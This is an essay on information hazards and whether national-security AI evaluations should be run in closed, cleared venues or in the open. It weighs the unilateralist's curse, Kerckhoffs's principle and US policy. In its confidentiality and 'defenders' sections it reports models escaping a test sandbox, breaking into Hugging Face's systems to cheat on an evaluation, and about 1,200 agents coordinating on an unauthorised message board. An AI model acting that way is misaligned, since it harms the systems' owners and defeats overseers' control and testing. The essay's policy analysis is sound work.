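# Information hazards as a reason for closed national-security evaluation of AI

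## Information hazards and the places where dangerous AI capabilities are tested

Governments and AI companies run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a new AI model could do serious harm or help someone do it, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. To write such a test, experts have to specify which steps toward the harm are hard and what a correct answer to each hard step looks like. Parts of that material could help an attacker if they leaked. Some people therefore argue that these tests belong in government venues that admit only vetted people, and that organisations that write public technical standards should stay away from them. Others worry that outsiders cannot tell whether a test is good if they cannot check it.

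### What counts as an information hazard

The term "information hazard" comes from philosophy. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Because the information must be true, the definition excludes propaganda, as well as a recipe for poison that does not work, though such a recipe may do damage in other ways.

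Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by how the information is communicated. Four of his types are relevant to AI testing, and bicycle theft can illustrate them.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the code to a particular lock. Bostrom's example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The closest equivalent in an AI evaluation is the answer key.

An idea hazard is a general idea that can enable harm even without the details. Someone who hears that a household tool can open a popular lock can work out how to do it. Bostrom added that showing something is possible can be enough to lead others to repeat it. A published finding that a model had helped beginners complete a step that used to stop them would be such a demonstration, even with every technical detail removed.

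Attention hazards arise when someone draws attention to information that is already public. For example, a police notice naming the worst-guarded bicycle racks saves a thief from searching the city, even though anyone could have found them by looking. Bostrom argued that an adversary must search among a vast number of possible ways to do harm, so the better defenders get at identifying their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to the adversary. A government's list of the threats it has chosen to test can therefore be hazardous even if everything on it is already on the internet, because the list shows which threats its experts fear.

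The template hazard, the least familiar of the four, is the danger that information gives others a pattern to imitate. Bostrom mentioned bad role models, as well as working processes and organisational structures that a competitor might copy. A documentary about a well-run gang of bicycle thieves might teach a viewer how to divide up the work, even if it revealed no codes or new tricks. In AI testing, the closest equivalent is a complete set-up, including the software that gives a model its tools and the instructions that got the best performance out of it. Someone could copy the whole set-up and use it against a real target.

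None of this amounts to a case for secrecy, and Bostrom did not offer it as one. He left open how common or serious the harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it. Clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden information is valuable. He also warned that restrictive policies have often served the people who run them. But he also described the harms of openness.

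### How an evaluation works

The AI Security Institute, the UK government's testing body, begins its evaluations with a threat model, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A threat model describes who might do what harm, by what route, and where an AI model would make the difference. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, asks evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources that actor already has, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the human and physical obstacles that remain. The actor matters because a model that explains uranium enrichment is little help to a person with no centrifuges but more help to a state that has them. The UK institute notes that this first step, when done in detail, often requires highly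 sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might take them.

Evaluators can choose from several kinds of task. The cheapest is a set of hundreds of questions that a computer submits to the model. In agent tests, the model works through a longer job with software tools. A common format in cybersecurity is "capture the flag", where the model must find a piece of text that the evaluators have hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, experts in the field probe what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. The slowest kind is the uplift study, which measures the extra ability a person gains from using a model, compared with other available tools. One group of people gets the model, another gets, say, a search engine, and the evaluators compare how they do.

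The institute arranges its tests in tiers. A light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks from start to report. If it reveals something worrying, the institute does more manual work and then, in serious cases, full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study over several weeks.

Almost no task is the real thing, since a faithful test of whether a model can help cause mass harm would itself be dangerous. Evaluators use stand-ins, and a great deal hangs on which stand-in they pick. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also reports a trial in which 153 participants did hands-on laboratory work, and there the models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a multi-stage task. Someone who saw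 only the first result would be alarmed, and someone who saw only the second would relax. (Newer models have since overtaken the ones in the laboratory trial, so its comfort has a short shelf life.)

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability during a test. Evaluators rewrite their instructions, give the model extra training in the subject, connect it to tools, or break the safeguards that make it refuse. In the United States, developers often give government testers versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). Too little elicitation produces a falsely reassuring score. If evaluators tune their set-up on the same tasks they later use for the test, the model looks more capable than it is, so the UK institute keeps the two sets of tasks separate. A score is nearly impossible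 to interpret without an account of the elicitation behind it.

Grading is simple for a hidden flag, which the model either finds or doesn't. Open-ended questions need a rubric, in which experts list what a full or partial answer must contain. A second AI model usually applies the rubric, and the evaluators calibrate its marks against those of human experts. In a biological test, the rubric may be the most hazardous document the evaluators hold, because it gathers the correct components of steps that most people get wrong.

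A score also needs a baseline. Evaluators compare the model with human experts, or with novices if the threat model is about novices, and must decide how much time those people get, whether they may use the internet and whether anyone pays them to try hard. Early work often lacked such a baseline. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), worked with the security company Trail of Bits to divide a cyberattack into separate tasks and score language models on each against expert performance. The findings relied on the experts' judgement and did not include a measurement of how people did without a model, so they could suggest uplift but not measure it. By early 2024, two small trials in biology had included that comparison. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*,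 noted that neither trial had found a statistically significant advantage over search engines in planning an attack, and warned against reading the results as a forecast.

The threshold is the test result at which a model is treated as dangerous and further measures apply. Ideally, evaluators set it before they see any scores. The UK institute described it as a long-term goal to tie each threshold to a set of tests and say in advance which results would cross it.

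Finally, developers usually publish a report with a new model, called a "model card" or "system card". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for the chemical and biological parts of these reports, requires developers at minimum to state which capability each evaluation measures and which threat model it informs, including the type of actor and the form of misuse. For full credit, they must also justify their choice of test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a follow-up study, compared three developers' reports with this standard. It observed that several developers already give many of these details to government institutes, and argued that a wider pool of reviewers could improve the methods.

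### Four layers, and what there is to hide in each

It helps to divide an evaluation into four layers, illustrated here with an imaginary test of whether a model helps beginners steal bicycles.

| Layer | What it covers | In the imaginary test |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Who is tested and what follows | Every new model takes the test before release; a bad result delays the release |
| Method | How the test is built and scored | Beginners get an hour with the model or with a search engine; a locksmith marks their plans |
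| Contents | The actual tasks and answers | The makes of lock in the questions, and the way into each |
| Results | What was found | The group with the model opened twice as many locks |

The dispute is about which of these layers should be closed. Nobody in it proposes publishing the answers to a bioweapons test, and hardly anyone wants secret rules. The disagreement is about the layers in between and how cleanly those layers can be separated. Data hazards are mostly in the test's contents, but a method can serve as a template, and an overly precise threat model reveals much of what the questions contain. A result can be an idea hazard by itself.

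Evaluators also withhold information for reasons unrelated to weapons. The UK institute said in its 2024 account that it kept the details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation, a concern that would apply equally to a test of arithmetic. The risk is real. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. Protecting trade secrets is another reason for confidentiality. Neither reason calls for security clearances, and an argument for closed testing that relies on either is not an argument from information hazard.

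### Who gets into the room

In a closed venue, only people admitted by a government can take part in evaluation, and outsiders cannot see the work. Such a venue may use classified information or information that is restricted but unclassified. Classified information is secret under national law, and the state can punish anyone who discloses it without authority. Restricted but unclassified information has no such status, and people withhold it because of a contract, a policy or their own choice.

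Classified government testing has the strictest limits on who can take part. Participants need a security clearance and a reason to be there, which excludes most academic scientists and nearly all foreigners. The agreements the US government announced with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 provide for testing in classified environments.

Only officials, the developer's staff and outside experts invited by the agency have access to restricted but unclassified government testing. The public sees what the agency decides to release, which can be substantial. For example, NIST has published findings from its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. But the UK's AI Security Institute says it cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

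Private evaluators work under contracts or agreements with a developer or a government, which specify who sees what. For its early work the UK institute used Trail of Bits, the AI company Faculty and two specialist AI safety organisations, METR and Apollo Research. Such arrangements need not be very secret. METR and Apollo both published reports on the work they showed the British government.

The members of a consensus standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), agree on technical standards and publish them. The body does not test models, but its members could write the rules and methods that others use to test them. The question about standards bodies therefore concerns the first two layers far more than the answer key.

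Three government bodies recur in this dispute. The American testing centre is part of NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026, after a presidential order in September, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The order told agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The centre's remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes leading unclassified evaluations of national-security risks and helping industry develop voluntary standards. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased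 models.

The centre also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings in other parts of the government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the members at its founding in November 2024, among them the Defense Department with the National Security Agency, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

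Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and it tests leading models before their release. It releases many of its tools for free, including Inspect, the software it uses to write its tests, but keeps much of what it runs with them private.

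People who argue about where this testing should happen hold one of three positions. Supporters of closed evaluation hold that a test's method and results are hazardous as well as its contents, so people with clearances should do the work in closed venues and publish only what is safe. Supporters of open evaluation hold that a test deserves trust only if outsiders can inspect and repeat it, so everything should be public except the parts where someone can identify a specific danger. A third group would publish the rules, the method and the general results but keep the contents secret. CSIS recommends roughly this when it asks developers to disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse.

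## The case for security-cleared evaluation

The argument for closed venues draws on biosecurity research, on American government policy and on work about who should write AI evaluations. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A realistic test of a dangerous capability contains dangerous knowledge.
2. A consensus standards body must show its drafts to all its members and then publish the result.
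3. Nobody can undo a disclosure, whereas a government can lift secrecy later.
4. Governments hold knowledge about threats that they may not share with outsiders.
5. Therefore such tests belong in closed venues, among people with security clearances, and standards bodies should leave them alone.

### Why a good test would be dangerous to publish

Supporters take much of their reasoning from biology, where scientists were debating what to publish long before chatbots became a concern. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) argued that biological information was overtaking biological materials as the main security concern, and that existing safeguards handled it poorly.

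A dangerous project has been compared to a puzzle with several missing pieces. In this comparison, the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous, and it may be practical know-how rather than a discovery. The comparison fits AI evaluations well because their questions concentrate on the hardest steps. A question that defeats most trained scientists reveals far more about a model than one any biology student can answer, but it is also far more useful to an attacker. If that is right, evaluators cannot make a test more realistic without also making it more hazardous.

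How much a leak matters also depends on who might use it. If the likely attackers are a few capable states, Lewis and colleagues reasoned, an easy discovery can be shared widely, because those states probably know it already. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery alone. Evaluators who test whether a model helps novices worry about the second group.

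Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is a real case of an attention hazard. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), a guide for newcomers to the field, cites a 1999 email by Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda. He wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make.

Some biosecurity advice comes close to recommending security-cleared venues. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find gaps in the screening of synthetic DNA orders to take as few steps as possible toward a real biological hazard. It also advises them to leave any laboratory demonstration to threat professionals working under security classification. An AI evaluation that moved from written questions to hands-on work with dangerous material would raise the same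 concern.

This premise holds only if the test gives an attacker something substantial beyond what is already widely available, and if harmless stand-ins are inadequate. If evaluators could predict a model's usefulness for weapons from its performance on harmless laboratory tasks, they could publish those tasks and skip the dangerous ones. Supporters who want to close the method as well as the contents must also show that the method is hazardous by itself. Bakerlee and Alexanian's list of topics that seem safe to discuss includes publicly disclosed methods for measuring what language models can tell people about well-known biological weapons. They were more worried about models' ability to come up with new ones.

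### Why the number of readers matters

ISO's members are national standards bodies, including China's. They send experts to committees, which circulate drafts, vote on them and publish the outcome. If a draft contained hazardous material, everyone who handled it could pass it on.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why the unilateralist's curse is a problem even when everyone means well. The curse arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, and each decides alone whether it would serve the common good.

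Suppose ten people hold a test item that is in fact too dangerous to publish. Each judges it independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe and publishing it. The chance that a given holder keeps quiet is 0.95, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. That leaves a 40% chance that at least one of them publishes. In general, with N holders who each err with probability p, the chance of publication is

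P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 25 people hold an item and each independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly releasing it, the chance that at least one does is 72%. Adding holders can offset the benefit of extra care. Fifty holders who each err 1% of the time are about as likely to release the item as ten who each err 5% of the time.

Nobody in this example is malicious or especially careless. The group's average judgement may be excellent, but the outcome depends on its most optimistic member, and a larger group is likely to have a more extreme one. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues model each person's estimate of the benefit as the true value plus a random error. If a step is harmful by as much as a typical error (one standard deviation), a group of four has about an even chance of taking it by mistake.

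Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the unilateralist's curse with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. They believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by letting a security elite escape public scrutiny, and that this outweighed the help they might give to countries seeking the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether the reconstruction of an extinct relative of smallpox was another case of the curse. Bakerlee and Alexanian also warned newcomers that even if twenty-four people discover a hazard and keep it to themselves, the twenty-fifth can still spread it irreversibly.

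Holders of hazardous information could try to escape the unilateralist's curse by discussing whether to publish, but they would have to show one another the information, and that may be the disclosure in dispute. Each of them could instead correct for the curse privately, by publishing only when the benefit looks large. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, emphasizes this possibility and attributes the curse to people's failure to allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues had worked out how large the correction should be, but they doubted that real people could usually do the calculation.

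Their remaining remedy is for the holders of the information to hand over the decision to publish. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias toward publication, because the outcome would no longer depend on the most optimistic judge. Their more serious suggestion was to defer to laws and institutions that discourage people from acting alone. Supporters of closed evaluation can present a cleared venue as such an institution, because one authority decides what to release and everyone else complies, even those who disagree.

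This part of the argument makes several assumptions. A standards body would have to circulate the hazardous layers of an evaluation, not just rules about who takes the test. The 40% figure also assumes that holders err independently. Ten colleagues with the same training may all make the same mistake or all avoid it, in which case the chance that at least one errs is much nearer 5%. The closed venue must also have fewer holders than the open one, or restrict them more tightly, and even the American taskforce started with several government departments and ten national laboratories. National secrecy also leaves each country free to decide for itself, so the most optimistic government may still publish.

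Bostrom and colleagues raised a more general doubt about their own remedy, because much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied the consensus. Daniel Ellsberg's cleared colleagues would presumably have voted against his leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War.

### Why supporters would rather be too secretive at first

The curse is worse when a mistake is permanent. If officials wrongly keep a document secret, they can release it next year. If they wrongly release it, they cannot make its readers forget. Lewis and colleagues therefore held that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating the danger tends to cost more than overestimating it. (They added that information which clears up the uncertainty is very valuable.)

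Even a hazard that others will soon rediscover may be worth hiding for a while. Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrated this with an example they admitted was contrived, in which a new weapon design accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If those who know about the design keep quiet, others will find and discuss it in ten years, so the world will be exposed for 20 years. If someone publishes it today, the exposure lasts 30 years, or 50% longer. Assuming risk is proportional to exposure, the design's contribution rises from 5% to 7.5% of the original total.

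Bakerlee and Alexanian described the increase as 2.5 percentage points of overall risk, which overstates it on their own assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe had been 10%, it would become 10.25%, which would still be a large increase for one publication to cause.

They also thought that disclosure helps less in biology than in computing. When researchers report a flaw in a program, its makers can usually fix it. A weakness in the human immune system has no equivalent fix, and the best defences, such as cleaner indoor air and adaptable vaccines, may be the same whether or not anyone knows about the particular threat. By this reasoning, secrecy is easier to justify for biological tests than for cyber ones.

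Timing is another reason to choose a closed venue from the start. In 2011 two teams of scientists showed that a lethal bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. A US advisory board recommended against publishing the papers, but one team had already presented its work at a conference, and the board's objections became a public controversy. Lewis and colleagues warned, as Bostrom had, that trying to suppress information late can draw attention to the hazard. They wanted scientists to consider the danger before starting the work, which in AI testing would mean before anyone wrote the questions.

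The same paper contains the best evidence that secrecy can itself do harm. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence. This made misuse harder, but it also sharply limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their findings contradicted the original claims that the sequence was new and that existing antitoxins did not work. Lewis and colleagues thought that wider disclosure might have been better in this case. They were more wary of publication in the case of a 2001 paper in which Australian scientists described a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The worst outcome there was a vaccine-resistant smallpox, so publishing needed a stronger justification.

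The argument that secrecy is reversible therefore holds only if the harm secrecy does in the meantime is smaller than the harm from disclosure, or at least easier to repair. It also requires somebody with the power and the inclination to lift the secrecy. The unilateralist's curse can work in reverse here, because, as Bostrom and colleagues pointed out, the mathematics is the same when any one person can block a step. If ten officials can each veto a release, and each independently mistakes 5% of harmless documents for dangerous ones, about 40% of harmless documents will stay secret.

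### What governments know, and what the law keeps secret

Some of the knowledge that would improve a test is already secret. An intelligence agency may know which groups are seeking a weapon and where they are stuck. Evaluators without this knowledge have to guess which bottlenecks matter, and may spend months testing the wrong ones. This is why the members of the American taskforce contribute expertise. NIST announced that they would jointly develop new evaluation methods and conduct risk assessments and red-teaming.

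American law leaves evaluators little choice where nuclear weapons are concerned. Information about how to design, make or use these weapons is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone creates it, without any official having to classify it. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the practice to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Officials there treated all atomic-energy information as secret from birth, and gave little thought to the principles for releasing any of it until around the end of the war. The book also describes how Congress continued these controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which named the protected information Restricted Data.

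The present definition comes from the 1954 version of the act. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry, it covers all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is information that officials have declassified or otherwise removed from the category. This information is therefore secret until an official decides that disclosure would be safe, whereas most other government information becomes secret only after an official decides that disclosure would do damage. According to the government booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, Congress made secrecy the default because nuclear weapons seemed so uniquely destructive that only extraordinary measures could slow their spread.

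The law can apply to people who have never seen a secret document. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) recounts how the government went to court to stop publication in *The Progressive*, even though the journalist had worked from unclassified material. By the same logic, a private evaluator who assembled a realistic bomb-design question from library books could be creating Restricted Data.

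American law has no such category for biology. A 1985 presidential directive, quoted by Lewis and colleagues, set the opposite presumption, that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Nuclear weapons are therefore the clearest case for cleared testing, but they may be a poor guide to other threats. To extend the argument to biological and cyber threats, supporters must show that the government's unshared knowledge about them would make a real difference to the tests. They must also explain why officials could not turn that knowledge into unclassified advice for outside evaluators.

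### How the United States has divided the testing

For a time, American policy divided AI evaluation according to how sensitive the underlying knowledge was. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) gave the AI Safety Institute the lead in voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously.

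Other agencies were to add classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, had 120 days to develop rapid tests of how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department and its National Nuclear Security Administration were to test for nuclear risks, and their tests could draw on Restricted Data and classified information about threats. The nuclear agency has also worked with the AI company Anthropic on nuclear safeguards.

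For chemical and biological risks, the AI Safety Institute was to run unclassified tests and advise developers on how to measure the relevant capabilities, while several agencies drew up a roadmap for classified tests. Biden wanted that roadmap to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development. The risk of such a mistake is a further reason for care, and secrecy could increase it because foreign governments cannot see what the tests involve.

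President Trump rescinded that memorandum in June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The NIST centre still lists unclassified evaluation among its tasks, but the 2024 division no longer has the memorandum's authority. The new document directs the NSA and other security agencies to prepare standard methods for testing AI in national security "at appropriate classification levels". White House officials are to review these methods before publication "where appropriate", so some of them may become public.

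He had gone further on cyber capabilities a few days earlier. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring them. The director of the NSA consults other officials and then sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers and researchers receive the assessments "as appropriate". Developers take part voluntarily and can give the government up to 30 days' access before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The arrangement keeps much of the method and the results secret, as supporters of closed evaluation would wish, but the order does not explain why the process has to be classified. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that by August the NSA had a key role in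 the government's voluntary testing programme and its deputy director wanted access to "all" models.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and the NIST centre about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

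Officials kept the discoveries secret for months before the NSA issued a public warning and guidance on stronger encryption, which told the public enough to prepare. The discoveries came from research rather than a dangerous-capability evaluation, but their handling follows the premise about reversible secrecy quite closely.

### From the premises to a closed venue

The four premises are not enough to establish the conclusion. Closed venues must also keep their secrets and test competently. A venue with poor security would gather the most hazardous material in one place where it could be stolen, and an incompetent one would give false reassurance. The benefits of secrecy must also exceed what is lost when outsiders cannot check the work, and there must be no narrower remedy, such as withholding the answer key and publishing everything else. Lewis and colleagues wanted more options between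 complete openness and complete secrecy, including checks on who gets access to particular information. A cleared venue is one such option, with very strict checks on access.

Experience in other industries offers some support for government involvement. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems for evaluating companies. Public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to play a larger part where the risks were high and the information was sensitive. But too much public involvement could make the system less efficient.

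Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) extended that comparison to individual tests in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Companies have a conflict of interest when they write tests for their own products. Private groups struggle to work with classified material on a large scale, and they cannot work with the most sensitive material at all.

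The memo assigned one of its three worked examples to government alone. In that test, evaluators use deep access to a model to draw out its full ability and see whether it can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The second example was an uplift study of whether a model helps people toward a biological weapon using unclassified information, and the third tested cyber misuse without access to the model's inner workings. Thurnherr and colleagues thought outside groups could develop these two with public funding, and that governments might also require AI companies to develop some tests that others could verify. They warned readers not to overestimate the need for clearances, because much of the work on biological evaluations requires none.

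## The case for open evaluation

Supporters of open evaluation start from the purpose of testing AI models, which is to give other people results they can rely on. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) described an evaluation as a second voice that tells the public whether a model is as safe as its developer says. If the evaluation is private, the public must trust the government as well as the company, and can check neither.

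Supporters of open evaluation give four main reasons for publishing by default: outsiders catch mistakes; defenders and small developers need the methods; rules that govern people should be public; and secrecy can conceal weak work or political pressure. A person can accept one of these reasons without accepting the others.

Much of the argument in 2026 has been about the voluntary framework that President Trump's June executive order called for, which would set out how developers submit models for government review. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies on 4 August and had no plans to publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, is suing to see it.

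### Outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss

An evaluation's rubric may give credit for a wrong answer, the human baseline group may have too little time, or weak elicitation may hide what a model can do. The people who built the test have trouble noticing these mistakes because they share the assumptions that produced them.

The formula behind the unilateralist's curse also supports open evaluation, because a flaw is more likely to be found when more people look for it. If each reader independently has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 49% with three readers and 89% with ten. Outsiders are more independent than extra colleagues from the same team.

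This argument assumes that qualified people read what evaluators publish. Anyone could inspect OpenSSL, the encryption software that protected much of the web, yet a serious flaw in it went unnoticed for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long distrusted security that depends on a secret design. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published an essay listing six requirements for a military cipher. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

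Suppose someone encrypts a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the system and the number is the key. This cipher fails Kerckhoffs's requirement, because an enemy who knows the procedure can try all 25 numbers in a few minutes. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so the enemy would need a faster method than trying them all.

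The principle has practical advantages. A system is likely to leak because many people have to use it, and it is expensive to replace, whereas a key is short, held by few people, and quick to change. Publishing the system also lets outsiders attack it before anyone depends on it. NIST chose the current American encryption standard this way. It invited proposals in 1997, let cryptographers around the world try to break the fifteen candidates, and picked a Belgian design in 2000. The US government later approved that design for protecting classified information.

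A sound AI test still measures what a model can do when the developer knows much of the method, such as how graders mark the answers and how much time the human baseline group had. Driving tests work the same way, since learners know what the examiner is looking for.

The analogy fails for the test's contents, which are partly its key. If evaluators publish the tasks and answers, developers can train models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores much less meaningful. But test contents are much harder to replace than a cipher key, because experts may need months to write new biological questions, while a new key takes almost no effort to make. Changing a stolen key also protects new messages, but writing a new test doesn't make a stolen answer about a weapon less useful, because the attacker wants the knowledge itself rather than a way to defeat the test.

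Evaluators are also often unable to separate an evaluation's method from its contents as exactly as cryptographers separate a system from its key, because parts of the method can be hazardous themselves. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore supports publishing the method where evaluators can make that separation, but it does not support publishing the answer key.

### The American presumption of open research

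American officials and scientists had a similar dispute in the early 1980s, when the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was collecting research from journals and conferences. In August 1982, scientists withdrew more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego because the Defense Department objected.

A National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported the following month. The Corson report found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a good deal of Western technology, but that open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead through productive research, to security by secrecy.

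The panel did accept that the government might restrict some unclassified university research, but only if four conditions held together:

- The field was moving quickly from science to application.
- The technology had direct military uses.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit soon.
- The United States was the only source, or shared the knowledge only with friendly countries whose controls were equally secure.

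Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189 dropped this intermediate category. It makes classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research when national security requires control. Otherwise, officials may not restrict how scientists conduct or report the research unless a statute provides for it. Fundamental research here means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development.

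A university group that used federal money to study how to measure uplift would have a good claim to this protection. A government agency testing a company's unreleased model would have a much weaker claim, because evaluators do not ordinarily publish all of that work. The directive also leaves officials free to classify research, so it is a poor argument against classified venues. It is a better argument against officials who want to hold back academic work without classifying it.

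### Defenders and smaller developers need the methods

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company published a 37-page technical report on the incident. On the same day, the independent evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack.

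Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) presents these reports as an example of how the field learns. Other developers could read them and look for the same behaviour in their own models, but they could not find out whether the government's framework tested for it or whether their planned fixes conflicted with federal requirements. The example does not make a case for complete openness, however, because the public was relying on the findings of outsiders, METR and Redwood, whom OpenAI had invited to investigate.

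Twenty-eight organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump that sharing a framework with only the largest companies puts smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left these smaller developers out of their discussions.

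Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, have a particular interest in public evaluation methods. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework excludes their models, so they cannot count on it for a government test before release. They also cannot recall a model after releasing it. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models, whose developers would then face requirements that most of them had never seen.

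Investors have made a commercial version of this argument in support of the lawsuit. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez*, Chavez (2026) recalled building data companies under demanding European and American privacy laws. Because those laws were public, entrepreneurs could design businesses to comply with them, and some companies existed only because the laws had created a need. He argued that secret rules favour established companies, which already know what the rules require.

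Griff Bohm invests in companies that measure AI safety and check compliance. In testimony quoted in Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), he said that investors can put a price on a burdensome rule but not on an unknowable one.

Chavez and Bohm both have money at stake, and neither the declaration nor the quoted testimony includes an estimate of the investment that secrecy has prevented. They want a specification to build to. A start-up could build a compliance product from the framework's requirements without seeing any questions about pathogens.

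### Rules that govern people should be public

The argument for public rules would apply even if every test item were extremely dangerous. Protect Democracy argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that courts cannot review a decision they cannot identify. Companies outside the programme cannot learn why officials excluded them.

State legislators face the same difficulty. The Protect Democracy memorandum quotes Josh Becker, a California state senator, on a bill that would create standards for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously. He said legislators could not align the bill with a federal framework they were not allowed to read.

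Undisclosed criteria had already affected one business. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two of its models. Arthur Rothrock, whose company sells litigation software built on such models, said that the company lost access without notice and that officials never disclosed their criteria. The department used export-control powers before the framework was complete, so his experience is evidence about secret criteria in general rather than about the framework.

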